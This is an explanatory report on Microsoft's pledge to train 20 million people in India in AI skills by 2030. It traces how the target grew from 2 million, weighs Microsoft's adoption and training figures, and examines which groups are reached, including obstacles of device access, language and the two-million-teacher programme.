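# Microsoft's pledge to train 20 million people in India in AI skills by 2030

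## What did Microsoft promise India in February 2026?

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Microsoft repeated its goal of equipping 20 million people in India with "essential AI skills" by 2030. It had set that goal in December 2025, when it doubled an earlier pledge of 10 million. At the summit it added a programme to train two million Indian teachers. It also said it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade in bringing AI to the Global South, by which it means the lower-income and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

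Indians usually call job-related training *skilling*, whether it is a short online course or a year at a vocational institute. Microsoft's AI skilling initiative in India is called ADVANTA(I)GE India. The company launched it in February 2024 and uses that name when reporting how many people it has trained. The initiative is run by Microsoft Elevate, an organisation the company created in July 2025 to manage its work with schools, nonprofits and training bodies worldwide. Nearly all the figures about the pledge, both targets and results, come from Microsoft. The company describes the people it counts towards its totals as "trained", a term that doesn't indicate how long their course was or whether they finished it.

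### The summit and the announcement

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised the summit, which opened on 16 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series of government-led meetings on AI. The series began in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The New Delhi summit was the first hosted by a country in the Global South, which made it a natural place for a company to talk about access to AI in poorer countries.

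Microsoft made the announcement on 17 February in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, a blog post by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer. They wrote that Microsoft was "on pace to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade" in the Global South. "On pace" is looser than a pledge because it describes a rate of spending that the company expects to keep up. Smith and Crampton didn't give a starting year, so readers cannot tell how much of the $50 billion Microsoft had already spent by then.

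Some press coverage made the wording firmer. TechRepublic's *Microsoft's $50B Plan to Close the Global AI Divide* (2026) called the sum a "commitment". *AI Summit*, from the Indian news agency IANS, kept "on pace" in its text but dropped it from the headline.

The money accompanies a five-part programme. The first part is infrastructure, which covers data centres and the electricity and internet connections they need. The second is technology and skills for schools and nonprofits, which includes the Indian training target, grants, donated technology and discounted products. The other three are making AI work better in more languages and cultures, supporting local projects that meet local needs, and measuring how AI use spreads.

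Most of the other parts also involve India. Microsoft's data-centre building in the Global South includes new sites there. For its language work, the company is helping to extend AILuminate, a set of AI safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, with a pilot collection of 7,000 text-and-image prompts for Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Smith and Crampton said that existing multilingual tests too often rely on machine translation from English and fail when a local expression shifts the meaning. Microsoft's researchers are also working with two organisations, Karya and The Collective Intelligence Project, on Samiksha, a method that bases tests of AI behaviour on how Indian communities use language. One of the local projects uses satellite images to track which rice farmers in India have adopted water-saving methods.

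This work affects how useful training can be, though it is not itself training. Smith and Crampton themselves say that AI systems perform less consistently in the languages billions of people rely on most than in English. A course in using these systems is therefore less useful to someone who will use them in Tamil, at least until the third part of the programme makes progress.

### The gap in AI use

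Smith and Crampton justified the whole programme by pointing to a gap in how many people use AI. They wrote that usage in the Global North, the richer countries, was "roughly twice" that in the Global South, and that the divide was growing. The claim comes from a series of reports in which Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, during a given period. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft (2026) put that share at 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South. The first figure is 1.75 times the second, so "roughly twice" somewhat overstates the gap.

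Microsoft has published two newer rounds of AI adoption figures since the summit. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) includes a rate for India. The company released its second-quarter figures on 21 September 2026, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) has the same numbers for the Global North and South. Neither article includes a second-quarter rate for India.

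| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, in percentage points | World | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 16.3% | 15.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 18.8% | not reported |

The divide has grown in every period when measured in percentage points, but the ratio of the Northern rate to the Southern rate has hardly changed, going from 1.75 in early 2025 to 1.78 in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft wrote that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, based on gains of 2.8 percentage points there and 1.3 in the South. Relative to each group's starting rate, those gains are about 11% and 9%. The gap is large by either measure, but much of the alarm about its growth comes from measuring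 it in percentage points.

India is near the middle of the divide. Its rate of 17.6% in the first quarter of 2026 was above the Global South average and just below the world average. It ranked 63rd of the 147 economies in Microsoft's table, ahead of China at 16.4% but behind the United States at 31.3% and the United Arab Emirates, which led at 70.1%. India's rate rose 1.9 points in the quarter, compared with an average of 1.3 points for the Global South. The national average does not show the size of India's technical population. Smith and Crampton counted 24 million Indian developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, where they are the second-largest national community.

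Close to a billion people in India are between 15 and 64, so 20 million is about 2% of them. If none of the 20 million had used AI before the course and all of them began using it afterwards, India's rate of AI use would rise by about two points, which is about what it gained between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. So even if Microsoft meets the pledge in full, the training can do little directly to raise the rate that Microsoft gives as the reason for it. The pledge's value has to lie mostly in how well people use AI, or in trained people, above all teachers, passing on what they have learned.

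Microsoft attributes low AI use to shortages of reliable electricity, internet connections and digital skills, and *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (The Star, 2026) repeats that explanation. The company's figures for basic digital skills are 70.1% in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South. For internet access they are 90.1% and 65.7%, and for electricity 98.1% and 88.9%. Training addresses the gap in skills but not the gap in internet access, which is slightly larger. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which Microsoft researchers set out the company's measure of AI use, also reports a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP. The correlation doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that skills are only part of the explanation.

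Microsoft estimates all these rates from anonymised usage data collected by its own software, rather than from surveys. The data comes from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft then adjusts for people who use other devices and for differences in internet access and population. The fewer Windows computers a country has per person, the more its figure depends on these adjustments, which matters in India because most people there go online by phone. The method is coarse in places. Twelve West African countries, including Benin and Togo, have the same rate of 10.1%, presumably because Microsoft estimated them as a group. India has its own figure, but a difference of a few tenths of a point from the world average is too small to be reliable. The rates also don't measure how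 often people use AI or what they use it for, which a training course would be most likely to change.

### What was new in February

Smith and Crampton wrote that Microsoft had set the 20 million target "last December", two months before the summit, after training 5.6 million people across India in 2025. At the summit they launched Elevate for Educators, the programme for two million teachers, which is to reach more than 200,000 schools, vocational institutes and places of higher education. They introduced it "as part of that commitment", so it belongs to the December pledge and is not an additional one.

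The 5.6 million figure is a result Microsoft reported for a year that had already ended, while the 20 million and two million figures are targets.

Some of these distinctions were lost within the week. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, covered a panel at which Amanda Craig of Microsoft spoke about AI skills. The article, for the magazine Business Today, said Craig revealed that the company had doubled its efforts to reach about 20 million Indians, but did not mention that Microsoft had published the target in December. Craig's quoted remarks added to the confusion. Craig said that Microsoft had trained 5.6 million Indians "this year", although Smith and Crampton gave that figure for 2025, then added, "so we actually doubled that commitment to 20 million people". Out of context, this sounds as if Microsoft had doubled a commitment of 5.6 million. It had doubled its earlier pledge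 of 10 million, which Craig did not mention in the passage.

TechRepublic made the opposite mistake. It correctly dated the 20 million target to December but reported that Microsoft had announced the teacher programme "last month", in an article published on the day of the launch. Craig told the panel that the company had "just announced" the programme that week. IANS avoided both mistakes, largely by quoting Smith and Crampton at length.

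The errors are small, but someone compiling Microsoft's promises to India from news reports could easily count the 20 million twice, once for December and once for February, or list the 5.6 million as a pledge the company has yet to fulfil.

### Two goals with the same number

The India pledge can also be confused with another Microsoft goal of 20 million, which Smith and Crampton mentioned in the sentence just before the one about India. When the company launched Microsoft Elevate in July 2025, it pledged that by 2028 it would help 20 million people, "in and beyond the Global South", earn credentials in AI skills that employers want. A credential is a certificate or badge showing that a learner has met a stated requirement.

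The worldwide goal is older than the Indian one and is due two years sooner. It also appears stricter, because people must earn a credential to count towards it. Smith and Crampton attached no credential to the Indian goal, which is to teach "essential AI skills".

Neither they nor the press reports explain how far the two goals overlap. They do write that, in setting the Indian goal, Microsoft "advanced this work", which makes it sound like a continuation of the worldwide effort. Going by the wording alone, a student in Pune who earns a Microsoft AI certificate in 2027 would count toward both goals. A classmate who takes a short course and gets no certificate might count only toward the Indian goal, as might one who earns the certificate in 2029, after the worldwide deadline. The two goals together could come to little more than 20 million people if Microsoft counts people like the first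 student toward both, or to 40 million if it counts each person toward only one.

TechRepublic and IANS both reported the two goals together, with the correct places and dates, but neither answered the question Smith and Crampton had left open. The figure of 5.6 million people does not answer it either. Everyone it covers lives in the Global South, but Smith and Crampton did not say how many of them had earned a credential, so the figure cannot be used to measure progress towards the worldwide goal.

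## How did the target grow from 2 million to 20 million people?

In February 2024, Microsoft pledged to train 2 million people. It raised the target to 10 million in January 2025 and to 20 million in December 2025. In November 2025, it reported that it was already more than halfway to 10 million. All the totals in the table come from Microsoft.

| Date and place | Occasion | Reported as trained | Goal |
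|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024, Mumbai | Visit by chief executive Satya Nadella | none yet | 2 million by 2025 |
| 7 January 2025, Bengaluru | Visit by Nadella | 2.4 million in 11 months | 10 million by 2030 |
| November 2025 | Blog post before Nadella's next visit | 5.6 million in 10 months | 10 million by 2030 |
| 9 December 2025, New Delhi | Visit by Nadella, who met Prime Minister Narendra Modi | 5.6 million since January 2025 | 20 million by 2030 |

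### The announcements

Nadella announced the first target, 2 million people, at a business event in Mumbai. To meet it, Microsoft (2024) launched ADVANTA(I)GE India as part of Skills for Jobs, its existing worldwide training programme. The plan set separate targets for several groups, from schoolchildren to government officials, which add up to exactly 2 million.

Eleven months later, Nadella returned to India with a goal five times as large. Chen (2025) reported in *From civil servants to college students, Indians are getting trained in AI*, an article on Microsoft's news site, that the company had trained 2.4 million people and would train ten million more over the next five years. Microsoft had beaten its earlier target by a fifth, almost a year early if "by 2025" meant the end of that year, or just in time if it meant the start.

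Chen credited the 2.4 million to "a previous program of the same name". Microsoft later measured progress towards the 10 million from January 2025, so the earlier trainees did not count towards it. Chen named ministries, state governments and nonprofits as partners for the new goal, but did not divide the 10 million among groups as Microsoft had divided the 2 million.

Microsoft published the next total, 5.6 million people, in November 2025 in *Micro-degree, macro impact*. The article mentions the figure in part of one sentence and doesn't say who the people were or what they had studied. Most of it is about a one-year AI course at government vocational institutes that had trained a little over 350 students. TelecomLive's *Microsoft announces major update on India’s AI-skilling programme* treated the total as the main news, noting that Microsoft had passed the halfway mark in ten months and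 that Nadella was due in India the following month.

Nadella met Modi in New Delhi on 9 December, and Microsoft announced the doubling the same day, describing its progress as "well ahead of the original goal". Like Chen's article, the announcement had no breakdown of the new number. On 10 December the labour ministry signed an agreement with the company. The ministry said in *Ministry of Labour & Employment Signs MoU with Microsoft* (2025) that the agreement would bring AI training to "millions of young people" through DigiSaksham, a joint programme begun in 2021.

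In November 2025, Microsoft said it had trained 5.6 million people in ten months. It repeated the figure in December, then in February 2026 gave it as the total for all of 2025. At a rate of about 560,000 people a month, the company would have trained roughly another million by the end of the year. Either training slowed sharply or, more likely, Microsoft kept using an old count, so any estimate of its pace in 2025 is approximate.

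### Training pledges before 2024

Microsoft had been making training pledges in India for years before it launched ADVANTA(I)GE India. In 2018, for example, it started CyberShikshaa, a cybersecurity course of more than 400 hours for women, with an industry body, the Data Security Council of India. By October 2022, according to Microsoft (2022), the course had trained 1,100 women, and more than 800 of them had found jobs in the field. The company then aimed to reach 45,000 women and disadvantaged young people within three years, about 40 times as many as had taken the original course. The larger programme included an awareness course for beginners, so its total could grow much faster than the number of people taking 400 hours of classes.

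Microsoft's training pledges reached the millions during the pandemic. In June 2020 it promised to bring digital skills to 25 million people worldwide by the end of that year. It offered free online courses, many of them through its subsidiary LinkedIn, along with job-search tools and low-cost certification exams for people whose jobs the pandemic had affected. The courses prepared people for ten occupations, including software developer, sales representative and customer service specialist.

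Nine months later the company put the worldwide total at over 30 million, with close to 3 million in India. In the first sentence of *Close to 3 million people in India acquire digital skills during COVID-19* (2021), Microsoft claims only to have helped people "gain access to digital skills". This is a weaker claim than the one in the title, because someone can have access to a free course without finishing or even starting it.

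In September 2020 Microsoft and NASSCOM FutureSkills, the training arm of India's software industry association, set out to teach AI to 1 million students by 2021. That was half the 2024 target of 2 million people. When Microsoft reviewed its Indian programmes in March 2021, it repeated the aim but gave no count of students.

Several smaller pledges followed. In October 2020 Microsoft and the National Skill Development Corporation, a public-private training body, pledged to teach digital skills to more than 100,000 disadvantaged women in ten months, using over 70 hours of material. In September 2021 Microsoft started an internship programme for more than 150,000 students in subjects including AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity, according to an announcement published by EY (2021). That December it promised to train another 100,000 people in cybersecurity by 2022, as reported in Business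 Standard's *Microsoft aims to skill 100,000 Indians in cybersecurity by 2022*.

Microsoft's largest earlier pledge in India was DigiSaksham, which it launched with the labour ministry in September 2021. The launch headline was about skilling 10 million jobseekers, the same number as in the January 2025 goal. The 10 million were to get access to Microsoft's course material on the government's job portal. The partners planned to train a much smaller group directly, a little over 300,000 people in the first year.

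Two months after the launch, members of parliament asked how many young people had benefited. The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Digi Saksham Programme* (2021) reported that 13,079 jobseekers had registered, 2,095 had trained in live online classes and 5,897 had studied at their own pace. That makes about 8,000 people trained, assuming nobody did both. Two months is too short to judge a programme, and DigiSaksham may well have grown quickly afterwards. But this is one of the few government counts published for these programmes, and it shows that far fewer people can take a company's training than are offered it.

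Microsoft had "engaged" 7.3 million learners in India by December 2022 (Pradhan, 2022, *Microsoft and LinkedIn engage 7.3 million learners in India*). It was then starting a new stage of Skills for Jobs, which aimed to train and certify 10 million people worldwide by 2025. Nadella had also promised to train 100,000 Indian developers to build AI software on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says 'AI is really in the air now'* (Nagpaul, 2024) describes that pledge as earlier than the one to train 2 million people.

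### What "AI skills" added

The 2024 pledge covered a broader range of AI skills than the earlier programmes. The NASSCOM classes of 2020 introduced undergraduates to building AI systems, teaching the basics of data science and machine learning on Azure. In 2024 Microsoft still offered technical courses, but it also wanted to spread what it called "AI fluency", which includes the ability to use finished products such as its Copilot assistant.

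Chen gave an example of the newer kind of training. Raghavendra Pratap Singh, a civil servant in Uttar Pradesh, took a one-day course that Microsoft ran with the state's IT agency. He learned to use Copilot and ChatGPT to summarise policy documents and draft official letters, and told Chen that a letter that might once have taken an hour now took 40 to 45 minutes. Because a course like this takes only a day and suits almost anyone who does office work, a target in the millions is far more practical than it would be if every learner had to write code.

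However, part of what Microsoft now describes as AI skilling continues its older digital-skills work. Singh's one-day course also covered cybersecurity and general office software. In 2021, DigiSaksham's courses included Excel, Azure, security and HTML. The December 2025 agreement puts AI in the same programme as cloud computing, cybersecurity and "productivity tools". People who attend mainly for the older subjects may therefore add to the AI total.

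### Why the target kept rising

Microsoft raised the target in much the same way both times. During a visit to India by Nadella, it cited a strong result and announced a bigger training goal together with a record investment in data centres and other infrastructure, worth $3 billion in January 2025 and $17.5 billion in December. Nadella was also visiting when Microsoft made its February 2024 pledge, but that announcement included no investment in data centres.

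Microsoft presented the training and the construction as one package. Its *Satya Nadella’s India Visit 2025* (2025) has the investment, new business partnerships and the 10 million goal on a single page. IndBiz, an Indian government website, also presented them together in *Microsoft announces US$3 billion AI and cloud investment in India* (2025), with the training goal directly under the headline. Because the increases were tied to visits by Nadella, the chief executive, their dates follow his calendar and don't necessarily show when the training outgrew its plans.

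Microsoft may still have raised the targets because more people wanted training than it had expected. Some evidence suggests strong demand. The one-year AI course at the vocational institute in Calicut drew nearly twice as many applicants as it had seats. In the survey results Microsoft published with the 2024 pledge, 78% of Indian workers said they lacked the right AI skills for their current work. Nagpaul cited a PwC report in which about 79% of Indian employees considered more digital skills extremely necessary over the next five years, compared with about 57% worldwide.

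This evidence explains the increases less well than it seems to. The Calicut course belongs to a programme with a few hundred students, and a long queue for a year of vocational training is weak evidence of demand for the short courses that can produce totals in the millions. The surveys suggest that many people want to learn, but Microsoft already had its own survey results when it chose the 2 million target. The change in pace is better evidence. Microsoft reported training about 220,000 people a month in 2024 and about 560,000 a month in 2025, and it could hardly have been sure in January 2025 that the rate would more than double. But the faster rate could reflect shorter courses or partners enrolling people in large groups, as well as individual demand.

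Each new target was much larger than the last but required a slower pace than Microsoft said it had already reached, which supports a sceptic's view that the company chose targets it was almost certain to beat. In January 2025, it had just reported training 2.4 million people in 11 months, and its new goal of 10 million in five years required only 2 million a year. Even if Microsoft has to train all 20 million people in the December target from the beginning of 2026, it needs 4 million a year, well below the 5.6 million it reported for 2025.

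The company's record on other goals supports the same conclusion. It passed its 2020 worldwide target of 25 million people by at least 5 million, though it reported this three months after the deadline. Microsoft's *Empowering the global workforce* gives a total of more than 12 million for the later Skills for Jobs goal of 10 million. By 2022, the company had already "engaged" 7.3 million Indians, more than three times the number it promised in 2024 to train. This last comparison is loose, since engaging a learner may mean very little and most of the popular courses had nothing to do with AI.

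This doesn't prove that Microsoft set easy targets on purpose. Companies often choose public goals they are confident of meeting, and a five-year plan has to allow for partners that drop out or funding that ends. Microsoft could also have kept the 10 million goal, which at its reported pace it would have reached in the summer of 2026, more than four years early. By doubling the goal, it gave up the chance to announce that early success and committed to more training.

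However, the arithmetic makes the increases poor evidence of unexpected demand. At the pace Microsoft reported in 2025, it would reach 20 million at some point in 2028, at least two years before the deadline. Another increase before then would fit the pattern so far, whether or not the training had become more popular. To show that demand had exceeded its plans, Microsoft would need to publish how many places it had expected to fill each year and how many people it had turned away.

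## Who are the people to be trained?

Two million of the 20 million people Microsoft has promised to train are to be teachers. The company doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of the other 18 million. The best guide to who it has in mind is its February 2024 plan for the original target of 2 million people, which it broke down by group.

### The 2024 plan

Microsoft planned to focus on rural areas and on Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities, which are smaller than India's largest metropolitan areas. It named five groups.

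| Group | People | Share | What Microsoft planned for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners reached through nonprofits | 750,000 | 37.5% | AI fluency and technical skills |
| Students and job seekers at rural vocational centres | 500,000 | 25% | Basic and advanced AI training |
| School pupils in remote and tribal regions | 400,000 | 20% | Awareness of responsible AI use and AI-related careers |
| Government officers | 250,000 | 12.5% | Essential knowledge of generative AI |
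| Young women at colleges in Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities | 100,000 | 5% | In-depth technical training |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 100% | |

Microsoft expected 2,500 nonprofits to train the largest group, 750,000 people, or 300 per nonprofit. This group was also the most vaguely defined, with Microsoft saying only that it included "underserved youths, young women, and jobseekers". Job seekers and young women also appear elsewhere in the plan, so the total of 2 million is correct only if nobody belongs to two groups.

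The 500,000 students and job seekers were to study at 100 centres, an average of 5,000 per centre. The one-year AI course at 33 government institutes had trained a little over 350 people by November 2025, or about 11 per institute. Microsoft must have planned much shorter courses for most of the 500,000.

The 400,000 school pupils made up a fifth of the 2 million people Microsoft said it would equip with AI skills, but its stated aim for them was to "raise awareness". A pupil can learn that AI careers exist without learning to use AI. Some pupils probably learned more, since Microsoft planned to reach them partly by piloting TEALS, its programme for teaching technology in schools.

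The 100,000 young women, the smallest of the five groups, were to get the most thorough training, along with AI credentials and help finding mentors, internships and jobs. Microsoft planned to use 5,000 trainers for them, one for every 20 women.

### Who has taken part so far

By January 2025 Microsoft had trained 2.4 million people, 65% of them women and 74% from Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities, according to *Microsoft to invest $3 billion in India, train 10 million people*, an article on the human-resources news site People Matters. About 1.6 million women were trained, but the 2024 plan had set aside only 100,000 places for women, so most of them must have come through the groups that were open to both sexes.

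The 74% is harder to interpret. It covers smaller cities but leaves out villages, which were also part of Microsoft's stated focus, so the other 26% could have come from Mumbai or from a farming district. It is also unclear whether learners were counted by where they grew up or where they study. Chen interviewed Jui Shrikant Bidaye, a student who grew up in rural Devgad and moved to Pune, one of India's largest cities, for college. Bidaye could count as rural or metropolitan, depending on which place was used. Chen also wrote that the 2.4 million included people with disabilities, but gave no number.

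Microsoft published no such shares for the 5.6 million people it reported training in 2025. The closest it came was in its November article about the one-year course, where it wrote that women must make up at least half of each intake and that nearly 60% of the students at the all-women institute in Bengaluru were first-generation learners. The course has only a few hundred students, so these figures are almost no guide to the makeup of the 5.6 million.

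A newer breakdown covers people who have earned credentials. Microsoft's *Democratizing access, opportunities, and impact for an AI-first India*, a web page with data to 30 June 2026, lists six groups:

- 1.83 million students
- 1.06 million learners reached through civil society partners
- 807,000 government officials
- 478,000 technology professionals
- 462,000 civil society workers
- 243,000 educators

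The figures for these groups add up to 4.88 million, but the page gives a total of 4.08 million, so the groups must overlap. Students probably account for much of the overlap. The page attributes only 1.11 million credentials to Microsoft's work in education, so many of the 1.83 million students presumably earned theirs through a nonprofit or a government programme. The page gives 5.42 million as the number of people trained, slightly below the total reported in 2025. It doesn't break down the 1.3 million without credentials by group.

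The list differs from the 2024 plan. More than three times as many officials have credentials as Microsoft originally planned to train. The plan didn't include technology professionals, and few people would call them underserved. Together with educators and civil society workers, these two groups come to as many as 1.99 million people, nearly half of everyone with a credential. Training them may still help poorer Indians, because officials and nonprofit staff can pass on what they learn or provide better services. But these people already have jobs, many of them desk jobs. The page gives no shares for women, smaller cities or villages, so outsiders can't tell whether the 65% and 74% reported in January 2025 still hold.

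### How the 20 million divide

The two million teachers are a tenth of the target and, by Microsoft's (2026) figures, about a fifth of India's nearly 10 million educators.

Microsoft also said that the teacher programme would expand "AI opportunities" for eight million students. If those students count towards the target, they and the teachers make up half of it. The company hasn't said whether the students count, or what they would have to learn to be counted. Two million teachers would normally teach about 40 million students, since India has over 200 million students, or roughly 20 for each educator. The eight million must therefore be a narrower group, perhaps students who will take an AI course themselves.

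Microsoft and its partners have named a few other groups without saying how many of the 20 million they will make up. In January 2025 Abhishek Singh, the head of the government's IndiaAI programme, said that a partnership with Microsoft would train 500,000 people, and emphasised underserved communities. Small businesses are a more recent addition. Business Today's *Microsoft to help 3,000 Indian MSMEs adopt AI in 60 days* (2026) describes a 60-day programme for 3,000 firms, run with the nonprofit Samhita–Collective Good Foundation. It has 6,000 participants, according to Makhana Mornings' *Microsoft’s India MSME AI programme adds a chatbot* (2026). Running a programme of that size every 60 days until the end of 2030 would train only about 150,000 people, less than 1% of the target.

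Microsoft also uses the ADVANTA(I)GE name for training aimed at companies. Its *ADVANTA(I)GE INDIA* page offers businesses free staff courses in AI, security and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Whether those employees count towards the 20 million would matter a good deal, because office workers with computers are much easier to reach than job seekers in villages.

The target of 20 million does not include the 310 million informal workers Microsoft mentioned in the same December 2025 announcement. These workers have no formal contract and lack the social insurance that comes with one. Microsoft said they would benefit from AI on two government websites: e-Shram, which connects workers to welfare schemes, and the National Career Service, which matches them with jobs. Microsoft is adding features such as automatic résumé writing. The workers are users of these services, and nothing in the announcement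 suggests that Microsoft will train them all.

Microsoft has not published how the 20 million will be divided among groups, so it can reach the total with any mix of people. A software engineer in Bengaluru counts as much as a first-time internet user in Odisha and takes far less effort to find and teach. Whether the pledge reaches people who don't already use AI depends largely on how Microsoft and its partners deal with the obstacles to taking part.

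### Access to phones and the internet

Between January and March 2025, India's National Statistics Office surveyed 34,950 households about their use of phones and the internet. The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) gives these figures for people aged 15 and over:

| | Rural women | Rural men | Urban women | Urban men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
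| Used a mobile phone in the past three months | 76.3% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 95.0% |
| Own a mobile phone | 48.4% | 80.7% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Used the internet in the past three months | 57.6% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 85.5% |
| Sent a message with a file attached in the past three months | 50.9% | 67.2% | 65.8% | 79.1% |

The widest gap between women and men is in owning a phone. More than a quarter of rural women use a phone but don't own one, compared with about 9% of rural men. About 76% of the rural women who own a phone have a smartphone, so only around 37% of all rural women own a smartphone, compared with 64% of rural men.

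Borrowing a phone may be enough for a call or a short video, but a self-paced course takes hours and often requires an account in the learner's name. *Digital dreams, gendered realities*, an analysis from Ashoka University's Centre for Economic Data and Analysis (CEDA), infers from women's lower smartphone ownership that many depend on shared devices. It also reports that the share of people who go online purely for entertainment is 10 percentage points higher among women than among men. Some of the women counted as internet users may therefore have little experience of using the internet to study or work.

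Among rural people aged 15 to 24, 91.1% of women and 95.7% of men had recently used the internet, but only 51.7% of the women owned a phone, compared with 74.8% of the men. The likely obstacle for young rural women is therefore getting enough time on a device, while many older women aren't online at all.

Access to computers is a further difficulty for the more technical courses. According to the National Statistics Office's *Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025), the full report on the same survey, 98.1% of rural internet users got online mainly through mobile data on a phone. Only 9.1% of rural households had a fixed or Wi-Fi connection. A learner can try out a chatbot on a phone, but writing a Python program or working through a large spreadsheet is much harder. Only 24.2% of people aged 15 and over said they had made an electronic presentation in the previous three months, and the interviewers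 didn't test their skills.

Internet access has improved quickly. The National Family Health Survey, a large government survey, found that 64.3% of women and 80.5% of men had ever used the internet in 2023–24, up from 33.3% and 51.2% in 2019–21, according to a summary by the Consulate General of India, São Paulo (2026). Women's use nearly doubled, but the gap between the sexes narrowed only from 17.9 to 16.2 percentage points. NDTV reported that the share of women with their own mobile phone rose from 53.9% to 63.6%. The internet figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because "ever used" is a broader measure than use in the past three months.

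The national averages also hide large differences between states. The News Minute's *Women’s internet use nearly doubles but access gaps remain* reports that the share of women who had used the internet ranged from 94% in Goa to 48.8% in Tripura, with Odisha at 51.8%, Assam at 53.5% and Chhattisgarh at 54.4%. Remoteness doesn't fully explain the low figures, since the mountainous north-eastern states of Sikkim and Mizoram reached 90.3% and 82.5%. Microsoft's small-business programme operates in Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Maharashtra and the Delhi region, but not in any of the four states with the lowest shares.

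Microsoft's figures suggest that training can reach women despite the gap in internet use between women and men. In the 2025 survey, 63.1% of women and 76.7% of men had recently used the internet, so women were about 45% of users if the two populations are equal in size. Yet they were 65% of the people Microsoft had trained by January 2025. Open online enrolment would be unlikely to produce that result. Microsoft's partners probably sought women out through colleges, vocational institutes and nonprofits, where learners can often use a shared computer. This kind of recruitment takes work, and Microsoft has since reported training people more than twice as fast. The missing figures for 2025 are therefore more important, because the company could have sped up by enrolling people who were easier to reach.

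### The language of the courses

People with a phone and a good connection may still be unable to follow a course in a language they don't know well. India's constitution lists 22 languages, not including English. Smith and Crampton called language "another major barrier" to the spread of AI, but neither they nor Microsoft's announcements of its Indian targets specify the languages of the courses.

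AI can help with this problem. Singh, the civil servant in Uttar Pradesh, told Chen that he uses it to translate court orders from English into Hindi. Venkatesh Deshpande, who is blind and works for an education nonprofit in Bengaluru, used it to translate computing terms from English into Kannada for a lesson. But both already knew how to use the tools. Beginners have to understand the course before they can use AI this way, and Ateet Dixit, who trains officials in Uttar Pradesh, told Chen that some people "don't even know what AI is".

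In November 2026 Microsoft and Samhita introduced a multilingual chatbot for the small businesses in their programme. They plan to offer it more widely, but Makhana Mornings reports that they have given no timetable. The chatbot is meant to help owners keep learning after the 60 days, so it will be of little use to anyone who couldn't follow the training.

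## How is the training of two million teachers meant to work?

Brad Smith launched Elevate for Educators on 20 February 2026 at a government school on Pandara Road in New Delhi, three days after announcing it. The school is one of Delhi's 75 CM Shri schools, all of which are due to adopt the programme. Microsoft said India was the first country in Asia to have it.

Microsoft plans to offer teachers new credentials, bring them into a professional community and set up training facilities at some of their institutions. It presents the programme as support for a new school curriculum. Under that curriculum, pupils study computational thinking, a step-by-step way of solving problems, from Class 3 (Grade 3) and AI from Class 6.

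### The size of the task

| Target | Number | In proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers to train by 2030 | 2 million | 400,000 a year over five years |
| Schools and other institutions to reach by 2030 | 200,000 | Ten teachers in each |
| Institutions to equip for AI | 25,000 | One in eight of those reached |
| Students to reach | 8 million | Four per teacher, or 320 per equipped institution |

India has nearly 1.5 million schools, with an average of about seven teachers each. To train ten teachers per institution, Microsoft will therefore have to train almost the whole staff at many schools or favour large schools and colleges. Training a whole staff would let colleagues help one another afterwards. Favouring large institutions would be easier to organise but would leave out many small rural schools.

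The eight million students may be those enrolled at the 25,000 equipped institutions. That would average 320 students per institution, which is plausible for a fair-sized school, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed that the two figures are linked this way.

The effort needed to train 400,000 teachers a year depends on the kind of training. If they all attended one-day workshops in groups of 50, Microsoft and its partners would have to run 8,000 workshops a year. A self-paced online course could train the same number of teachers with far less effort. Microsoft did not specify the length or format of the training when it launched the programme.

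Microsoft is running the same programme in the Philippines. Microsoft and the country's education department plan to train and credential 2,000 teachers by May 2027, according to Gadgets Magazine's *2,000 FILIPINO TEACHERS WILL EARN AI LITERACY CREDENTIALS FROM MICROSOFT AND DEPED* (2026). The Indian target is a thousand times as large, and Microsoft hasn't said that every teacher it counts towards that target must earn a credential.

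Microsoft does not appear to have published a count of Indian teachers trained since the launch. The nearest figure is for educators with credentials from its Indian AI training, who Microsoft says numbered 243,000 by 30 June 2026. That is about 12% of two million, but Microsoft does not link the figure to Elevate for Educators, and some of them may have earned their credentials before the programme began.

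### Credentials, community and capacity

The first part of the programme is a set of new credentials for staff at schools, polytechnics, vocational institutes and universities. Microsoft plans to develop them with "institutions of national importance", a legal status that India's parliament gives to leading public institutions such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. Microsoft hasn't said which institutions it will work with.

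Microsoft has also prepared a credential for the worldwide programme, with free courses for teachers. In a flyer, the company scheduled the credential's release for May to July 2026 and named ISTE+ASCD, an American education nonprofit, as co-developer. The credential follows the AI Literacy Framework, which describes what pupils should understand about AI. The OECD, the European Commission and the nonprofit Code.org led its development. The Indian credentials are to follow this framework too, along with India's national frameworks, so they may have much in common with the worldwide credential.

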